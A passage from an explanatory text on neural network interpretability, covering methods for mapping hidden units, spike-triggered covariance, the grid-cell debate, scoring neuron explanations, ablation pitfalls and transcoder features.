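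For a first-layer unit, the pre-activations at the three data points determine the whole map, because z = z₁ + s(z₂ − z₁) + t(z₃ − z₁). If they are 2, −2 and 1 at p₁, p₂ and p₃, the edge crosses the side from p₁ to p₂ halfway along and the side from p₂ to p₃ two-thirds of the way along. A later unit's map can contain bends and islands that can't be inferred from its values at the three points, so plotting it is more informative than plotting a first-layer unit's map.

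Points between the corners may be unlike anything in the data. Halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a car, for instance, is a double exposure. Outside the triangle, pixels can take impossible values. For example, at s = 2 and t = 0, the input is 2p₂ − p₁, which is negative wherever p₁ is bright and p₂ is dark. The two sides of the triangle that meet at p₁ usually differ in length and aren't at right angles, so plotting s and t on perpendicular axes with equal scales distorts distances. Drawing the triangle in its true shape fixes this.

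One plane is also a very small sample, since 1,000 data points define about 166 million planes. To compare the complexity of whole networks, Teney and colleagues therefore use many straight paths between pairs of training points instead of pictures. They add up how much the output rises and falls along each path, then average the totals. The same average for a hidden unit would show whether the many bends in one plane are typical.

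### Axes taken from the unit's slopes

The active subspace method chooses the plot's axes using the unit's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each input. At each data point, it multiplies every pair of slopes. It then averages these products over the data and puts the averages in a matrix with one row and one column per input. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the unit's mean squared slope along the corresponding direction. The two directions with the largest eigenvalues become the axes.

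The example unit shows how this works. Suppose each input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that B is almost never exactly zero. The gradient is then (3, 2, 4, 4) when B is positive and (3, 2, −4, −4) when B is negative, and each case occurs half the time. The table of averages is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
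| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The direction (0, 0, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 32 and (3, 2, 0, 0) has one of 13. These are the directions of B and A. The other two eigenvalues are zero, so the unit doesn't change along any remaining direction. Principal components wouldn't identify B and A, because four independent inputs with equal variance vary equally in every direction.

Averaging the slopes without first multiplying them in pairs would miss B completely, as with the mean gradients in the previous section. Active subspaces, like other gradient-based scores, depend on the scale of the inputs and can miss a unit that changes steeply somewhere but is flat at nearly every data point.

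### Spike-triggered covariance, step by step

Neuroscientists usually can't measure the slopes of a biological neuron's response, but they can present stimuli and record when the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. Spike-triggered covariance finds directions using only the stimuli and the spike times. *Computation in a single neuron* (Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek, 2002) applied it to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane produce a spike. The model neuron received only an electric current that changed over time, but the current's value at each moment of the recent past counts as a separate input. The method has six steps.

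1. Drive the neuron with a randomly fluctuating current and record the time of every spike.
2. Cut out the stretch of current around each spike. Here each stretch was a list of 200 numbers, or one point in a space with 200 dimensions.
3. Average these lists to get the spike-triggered average.
4. Measure how the lists vary around that average, as a 200-by-200 table of covariances, and subtract the same table for the current as a whole.
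5. Find the eigenvectors of the difference. An eigenvalue far from zero marks a direction in which the current varies more or less than usual around a spike.
6. Use two of these directions as axes s₁ and s₂, and colour each point by how common it is around spikes, divided by how common it is overall:

g(s₁, s₂) = P(s₁, s₂ | spike) / P(s₁, s₂)

A value of 3 means that a spike is three times as likely as on average.

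The third step alone can miss a direction for the same reason that an average gradient can. If a neuron fires when a signal is strongly positive or strongly negative, the two cases cancel in the average. But the signal varies more than usual around spikes, so its eigenvalue is positive. If the neuron fires only when a signal is close to one particular value, the variance is lower and the eigenvalue is negative. Some researchers instead divide one table by the other, as in *Type I and type II neuron models* (2008), and then compare the eigenvalues with 1 rather than 0.

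If the stimulus is Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve in every direction) and the neuron depends on K directions, the method is guaranteed to give K nonzero eigenvalues, barring unlikely coincidences. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could use this only as a rough guide because they studied spikes that followed at least 60 milliseconds of silence. Selecting for silence makes the remaining stimuli non-Gaussian and adds eigenvectors that describe the silence. The researchers identified these eigenvectors by checking whether they were still large in the silent period long before the spike. With 80,000 spikes, they found that the first and fourth eigenvectors belonged to the spike itself.

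The first of these two directions closely resembles the spike-triggered average, and the second is close to its rate of change. Both measure changes in the current, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the model neuron as essentially an edge detector for currents. This differs from the common simplification that neurons add up their input until it reaches a threshold.

The researchers plotted 10,000 spikes on the two axes. The spikes formed a curved shape, and s₂ was negative almost as often as positive. This map ruled out a simple threshold model, in which the neuron filters its input and fires when the result crosses a threshold from below. The two directions alone could not rule that model out, because it would produce two similar ones. But all its spikes would have nearly the same value of s₁ and a positive value of s₂, since the signal has to be rising when it crosses the threshold.

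The researchers also found that, at a time resolution of 3 milliseconds, the two directions capture 75% of the information that the current provides about when an isolated spike occurs. The information from the two directions levels off at about 4.1 bits per spike, compared with 3.2 for the spike-triggered average alone. To recover more, they sorted the stimuli into eight groups by their value along the spike-triggered average and computed a new average for each group, which let the second axis change direction across the map. The resulting curved surface captures about 90% of the information at a resolution of roughly 1 millisecond. It bends through at least four directions besides the spike-triggered average, so a single flat map cannot show it.

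Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that these axes are generally not the principal components of the stimuli that precede spikes. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much those stimuli vary, while this method ranks them by how much the variation differs from normal. Rotating s₁ and s₂ within their plane gives an equally valid map, so one axis by itself doesn't mean much.

### Natural images and maximally informative dimensions

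The guarantee for Gaussian noise fails with photographs and recorded sounds. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, propose searching directly for the directions that carry the most information about spikes. For a candidate direction v, their method computes x = v·stimulus for every stimulus and compares the distribution of x before spikes with its overall distribution:

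I(v) = Σ P(x | spike) log₂[P(x | spike) / P(x)]

If v is unrelated to the response and uncorrelated with the relevant directions, the two distributions are the same and I(v) is zero. The method adjusts v step by step to increase I(v), and it can search for two or more directions together.

They tested this on simulated neurons shown 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs. The first neuron depended on a single known direction. The usual method, which takes the spike-triggered average and corrects it for correlations between pixels, gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.14 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. More data would not have helped, because the researchers had calculated that average exactly. Maximizing information gave a similarity of 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes.

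A second simulated neuron imitated a "complex cell" of the visual cortex. It fired if either |s₁| or |s₂| exceeded a threshold, apart from some noise, so its map is a dark square surrounded by a bright region. The best single direction captured about 60% of the information, but even a random direction had a good chance of doing as well, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Two directions captured about 90%, the same as the true pair within the measurement error. The recovered axes were rotated relative to the true ones, so the dark square would be tilted on a map that used them.

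The right number of directions was known in these simulations, but real neurons may need more than two. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a covariance analysis of motion-sensitive neurons in the fly that found a nonlinear computation in four dimensions. With either method, a researcher can test whether two directions are enough by adding a third and seeing whether the information rises by more than noise would explain.

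### Properties of generated stimuli

Axes with familiar names can be easier to read than abstract directions. If a procedure G turns two properties, a and b, into a complete input, the map shows h(G(a, b)). Operand plots are an example, since each pair of numbers produces a prompt.

The path through input space can curve as a stimulus property changes. For example, rotating a plain bar by 180 degrees brings back the original image, so the path is a closed loop and the left edge of the map adjoins the right. Other properties of the stimulus, such as size, contrast and lighting, have to be held fixed or averaged over, as single inputs would be.

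In an early example, *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to work out the curvature and orientation of simple surfaces from shaded images, then probed its hidden units with surfaces that differed in those two properties. The units' incoming weights resembled the receptive fields of visual cortex cells that researchers commonly regarded as bar or edge detectors, even though the network's task was to judge the shape of surfaces. Someone who probed such a unit only with bars at different angles could map its responses accurately and still miss what it contributes to that task. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a unit's function also depends on its outgoing connections, which they called its "projective field".

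One axis can also be a category. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, rebuilt a network that two neurophysiologists had designed to model neurons in monkeys. The network receives an encoded pointing movement and must identify the actor, which is the eye, the hand or both together. Belfiore and colleagues plotted each hidden unit's activation against the actor and the angle of the movement. Some tanh units stayed at almost the same extreme value at every angle for certain actors, but varied with the angle for the others.

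Such a unit can rule out actors. Suppose its activation is always close to 1 for the hand but varies with the angle for the eye. An activation of 0.3 then excludes the hand, while an activation of 1 may leave both possible. Belfiore and colleagues found that single units generally didn't contain enough information to identify the actor, but a group of them did. They also note that the results depend partly on which statements about the input the researcher tests, because testing every possible statement is impractical.

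*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) stud, using synthetic images, a family of units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers drew curves with different orientations and radii and recorded each unit's activation. Each unit responds most strongly near a preferred orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the units cover all orientations. Real photographs rarely contain the same curve at two angles with everything else unchanged, so synthetic curves isolate the effect of orientation much better. But they can't show whether a unit also responds to anything the researchers didn't draw.

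### Maps over an agent's position

The two axes can be position coordinates even when the network never receives position as an input. In path integration, an animal or a network tracks its location by adding up its own movements. A recurrent network, which carries its hidden activations from one time step to the next, can learn to do this from a sequence of velocities. To draw a position map, a researcher lets the simulated agent wander around an arena, divides the floor into small squares, and averages a unit's activation over all visits to each square.

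Each value on the map is a conditional average, so a variable that isn't plotted can create the pattern. For example, if the agent heads north twice as often along the west wall as elsewhere, the map of a unit that responds only to that heading will have a bright strip along that wall. Drawing a separate map for each heading would reveal that heading causes the strip.

Grid cells, which are neurons found in rats and other mammals, are active when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. A simple formula for such a map adds three cosine waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees. The egg-carton maps of modular addition are sums of two waves at right angles, which form a square pattern. Researchers usually measure how hexagonal a map is by comparing its pattern with rotated copies. A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees, but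 not by 30 or 90.

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino and colleagues, 2018) and *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported similar patterns in trained networks. Nobody had designed individual units to have these maps, which suggested an appealing explanation for the biological cells, that grids develop because they are a good solution to path integration.

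In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical account of why the patterns form. They developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. The account depends on two conditions in addition to the task. Activations can't be negative, and the outputs that the network learns to produce must have a "centre-surround" shape, with a peak surrounded by a shallow dip. These outputs imitate place cells, which are neurons that are active around one location.

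The shape of the target matters because it favours waves of a certain length. Take a narrow bump with standard deviation σ and subtract a wider one with the same volume and standard deviation √2σ. The strength of waves with spatial frequency k in this target is

e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−σ²k²)

It is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 1.18/σ, a wavelength of about 5.3σ. If the network reproduces the strongest waves in its targets, the spots of a hexagonal map will be about 6.2σ apart, or 62 cm when σ = 10 cm. A single bump without the dip is strongest at k = 0, so it has no preferred spacing. Requiring activations to be positive then favours hexagons over squares. This may be partly because three waves at 60 degrees can add up to a pattern that rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5, while the sum of two waves at right angles falls as far as it rises.

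### The dispute over grid cells

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, object that the grid-like units result mainly from the choice of targets. They trained networks with many combinations of settings. Almost all learned to path integrate, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the researchers had picked and tuned the targets to produce them. Simpler targets, such as position coordinates, have no preferred spacing that a grid could inherit. They add that the grid-like units lack key properties of biological grid cells and that the required targets may not be biologically plausible.

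Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, reassessing the analysis and simulations behind this objection in light of the earlier theory. That theory already set conditions for hexagonal grids, so it isn't contradicted when networks that don't meet them fail to form grids. The group's trained models also fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than models designed by hand.

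Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) disagree, arguing in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers insert the grid-like tuning separately, through mechanisms unrelated to path integration. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, they conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

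The two sides disagree less about the simulations than about what the simulations explain. The 2022 experiments contradict the claim that training on path integration is enough to produce grids. They are compatible with the narrower claim that grids appear when the targets and activations meet certain conditions. But that claim explains grids in the brain only if the brain meets those conditions too, and a position map from a trained network can't show whether it does.

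A recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), treats path integration as important but does not claim that it is enough. Cells active at several random places would encode position more efficiently than grid cells do, but a one-metre step north would change their activity differently depending on where the step began. In a grid, the pattern shifts in the same way everywhere, so a single rule can update it. The review therefore describes grid cells as the most efficient code for space that also supports path integration. It also warns that many different choices about architecture, training or regularisation (penalties that keep weights or activations small) could produce a pattern found in a trained network, and that testing all of them is often hard.

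Grid-like maps can also appear in networks that don't track position. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report them in navigation networks that rely purely on vision and in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, given suitable training settings. They take this as support for the view that grids are an effective way to represent information in general. The finding also makes a hexagonal map weaker evidence of path integration, since the non-spatial tasks involve no path to integrate.

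## Testing whether a unit detects what its map suggests

The sentence "this unit detects sums between 150 and 180" runs together three claims:

1. The unit responds to such sums on the inputs that the map covers.
2. It responds to such sums, and to little else, on every input the network might receive.
3. The rest of the network uses that response to produce its output.

A map shows only how a unit responds to the plotted inputs. A unit with a perfect diagonal band on its operand plot might also be active on phone numbers, and later layers might not use its output at all. A network can also depend heavily on a unit whose map nobody can describe.

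### Scoring a rule

A rule is easier to test than a description like "a diagonal band towards the top right" because it specifies which cells should be active. For a and b from 0 to 99, the rule "the sum is between 150 and 180" covers 1,054 of the 10,000 pairs. As an invented example, suppose a unit is active on 1,200 pairs, 980 of which satisfy the rule.

| | In the band | Outside the band | Total |
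|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 980 | 220 | 1,200 |
| Inactive | 74 | 8,726 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,054 | 8,946 | 10,000 |

The unit is active on 93% of the pairs in the band (980/1,054), and 82% of the pairs that activate it are in the band (980/1,200). Both percentages are necessary because a unit that was active everywhere would get 100% on the first, and a unit that was active on only one pair in the band would get 100% on the second. Overall agreement is a poor substitute because the rule matches 97% of all pairs here but would still match 89% if the unit were never active.

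These percentages are usually called precision and recall, but people disagree about which is which. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the rule as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their precision would be 93% and their recall 82%. Anyone who treats the unit as a detector of the band would swap the names. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.87 either way.

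A rule can score well even when a better one exists. Suppose the 220 active pairs outside the band include all 171 pairs with sums above 180. The simpler rule "the sum is at least 150" then covers 1,225 pairs, of which 1,151 (94%) are active, and those make up 96% of all active pairs. In that case, the band's upper limit was a mistake, which is easy to make because so few pairs on this map have sums above 180.

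The scores also depend on what counts as active. For a ReLU unit, any activation above zero is a natural choice. A sigmoid unit's activation is always above zero, so you have to choose a threshold, ideally before computing any scores. Nikankin and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold. If the rule covered n prompts, they counted the n most active prompts as active, which makes the two percentages equal.

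### The same problem in symbols, words and code

An operand plot keeps the prompt's wording fixed, so an obvious next test is to reword the prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita did this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote problems in all four operations as bare arithmetic, as Python code and as word problems. For each operation and format, they used 100 problems that the model solved correctly to find important neurons and another 100 to test them.

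In Llama-3-8B, the analysis covered the last token from layer 16 onwards. A quick gradient-based estimate picked 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, and activation patching then narrowed these to 200. The neurons that ranked highly in all three formats formed a shared set, with 784 neurons for addition.

The shared neurons matter for both addition and subtraction. When the researchers overwrote all the other MLP neurons in these layers with their average activations, performance on both tasks stayed close to normal if the shared set was large enough. Overwriting only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while overwriting the same number of random neurons had little effect.

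The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures occur because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because the model uses different neurons. However, the copied activations already carry the right answer. The result shows that later layers can use these neurons' activations in either format, but the original error could have arisen earlier, for example if attention copied the wrong number.

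A neuron shared between formats may not keep the same pattern in each. Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron in each format using Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and a neuron could have several labels. The table shows how often a neuron's labels in Llama-3-8B were identical in all three formats, and how often they would have been if the researchers had shuffled the labels among the neurons.

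| Operation | Identical labels | Identical after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The average is 30.6%, far above chance, but most shared neurons still gained or lost at least one label when the format changed. Partial agreement is higher, with two formats sharing on average 75% of the labels a neuron has in either. For multiplication the figure is 76%, but shuffled labels give 57%. The paper reports both 83% and 70% for addition. This discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers counted unlabelled neurons, because the two figures for multiplication agree and every shared neuron there had a label.

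Naganna and colleagues describe arithmetic as largely form-invariant at the level of neurons. This is a fair description of which neurons matter, but the evidence about their maps is weaker. The labels are broad families, such as "range of the result", and don't include the range's numerical limits. A neuron that responded to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 20 to 50 in code would keep the same label, although its two maps would look very different. A stricter test would take the exact rule from the symbolic map and score it, unchanged, on maps from code and word problems.

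### The interpretability illusion

All three formats still contain arithmetic problems, so they can't show what else a neuron responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave a well-known warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. In those from novels, characters took out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

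Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear label for the neuron. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But both also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random weighted sum of all the neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random combination of neurons.

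Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten that lie farthest in any direction are likely to be near each other and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the farthest sentences differ from one dataset to another. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, whereas an operand plot amounts to a single, very narrow one.

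The "neurons" in that study were coordinates of a layer's output, which have no activation function, so there was less reason to expect each one to have a meaning. But descriptions of MLP neurons have also failed similar tests. Huang and colleagues checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They sampled 300 from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score and tested each on text that fitted the description and on text that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50.

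GPT-4's score was high because it was based on only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". The number 2001 is unlikely to appear in five random excerpts, so the description can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about 2001.

A test on new text should include moderate activations as well as the strongest, because a polysemantic unit (one that responds to several unrelated things) can have one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several others at weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used an automated test of how easy it is to distinguish the examples that activate a unit from others. On their strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. On examples from the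 whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse, and their weaker activations formed several coherent clusters.

### Ablation and backup units

Testing whether the network uses a unit's response requires an intervention. If a unit helps with sums from 150 to 180, ablating it should harm the answers to those sums more than the answers to other sums. Nikankin and colleagues applied this logic in experiments on groups of neurons. A clear effect is good evidence that the unit matters, but the lack of one is much harder to interpret.

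Suppose units A and B are both 1 when the sum is in the band and 0 otherwise, and the next layer computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

The output is 1 if either unit, A or B, is on. Setting just one of them to zero changes nothing, so someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, but setting both to zero switches the output off.

Language models have a more complicated version of this problem, called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer often increases a later attention layer's effect on the output. This increase, together with changes in the MLPs, restored about 70% of the lost score at middle layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes a component's "true effect" unclear. It describes this as less of a problem for studies that only test whether a component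 matters, because a few components are so much more important than the rest that their effects stand out even when heavily reduced.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair is present before any ablation, because some later components, called counterweights, always oppose an earlier unit. Suppose a unit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the unit removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3, although nothing has been repaired. The unit's importance is 3 if its influence through the counterweight should count, and 5 otherwise.

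In each of four language models that had to judge statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Researchers changed these neurons' activations gradually and measured how 81 later components responded. In 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion, with 52 counteracting the signal and 16 reinforcing it. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a sudden change. But the researchers chose components whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words about truth, so components that counteract the signal may be less common elsewhere.

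### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation needs a replacement value. Common choices are zero, the unit's average over a dataset, and its value on another input. Ahmad and colleagues place all of these on one scale. Let a be the unit's activation on a prompt, and let m be the midpoint between a and its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. The "dose" of a replacement value v is then

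λ = (v − m)/(a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts' activations, and −1 gives each prompt the other's activation. In a made-up example, a unit has an activation of 3 on a true statement, 1 on its false partner, and 2.5 on average over a dataset.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
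| 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 2.5 (average) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |

Setting this unit to zero, which is meant to remove its signal, instead doubles the signal for the false statement and more than reverses it for the true one. Setting it to its average doesn't remove the signal either. Two researchers who ablate the same unit in different ways can therefore get opposite results even if their code is correct.

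A replacement can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, even if each unit's value is normal by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. With enough copying between inputs, some result always falls outside the natural activations, unless they fill a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

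An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues warn that such a state can activate a pathway the network never uses on real inputs, so that an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones mostly failed to identify these interventions. A better check was to rerun the intervention with later neurons restricted to their normal ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of activations was unusual.

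In the original versions of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment on matching verbs to subjects, but the search method in that experiment was designed to exclude the genuine signal. The problem therefore seems rare in ordinary use, at least in the form this check can detect. These interventions changed a model's whole state at one token, or one direction in that state, so the figures may not apply to ablating a single unit.

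### When one unit is the wrong object

Copying an activation from one input to another gives a more specific test than ablation, because the label predicts what the new output should be. Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model output 2001. Across several such tasks, they found no single neuron that could change the answer this way. Larger groups of neurons did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect of the whole layer.

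This doesn't contradict the finding that one or two neurons account for half of a true-or-false judgement, because a single unit can contribute a lot without determining the output. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the activation of one such neuron reduced the total margin in favour of the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67, but on average the model still favoured the right answer.

If information is spread over many units, an accurate map of one unit may reveal little about what the network computes. In the pair of units with p = 8, for example, neither unit's map shows the sum that the two encode together. It makes more sense to test such units as a group, and two measures can do this. Let the score be the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

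- Faithfulness is the share of the score that remains when everything outside the group takes its average activation.
- Completeness is the share that remains when only the group takes its average activation.

Faithfulness and completeness both use the score with all units at their averages as a baseline. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness can expose backup units. If unit B backs up unit A, and the group includes A but not B, the output survives when the group is ablated.

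Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these groups can be small. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to score nearly perfectly on both measures, which is comparable to the number of learned features needed. Groups made from coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no activation function of their own, had to be about 100 times larger. Neurons are therefore a reasonable starting point, although a small group can work well even if some members are polysemantic.

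Transcoders are meant to find units with clearer meanings, but many of their features nearly duplicate individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features were a small part of each transcoder, but in later layers they typically accounted for around half of all feature activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found features that matched the addition neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues and had similar operand plots. Ablating those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

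The other features are less dependable. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features in one had no close match in the other. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of those matched neurons. A feature that appears in only one training run may have a tidy map, but it could reflect the transcoder more than the model.

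Some features separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activate, and the transcoder combines neurons into features that respond specifically to red. Transcoders also have features for particular two-word phrases, which almost no single neuron in that model detects. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these concepts separately. Their main results cover only transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, whereas the operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a cross-layer transcoder. Before relying on a feature's map, it is worth retraining the transcoder from a different random start to check that the feature comes back.
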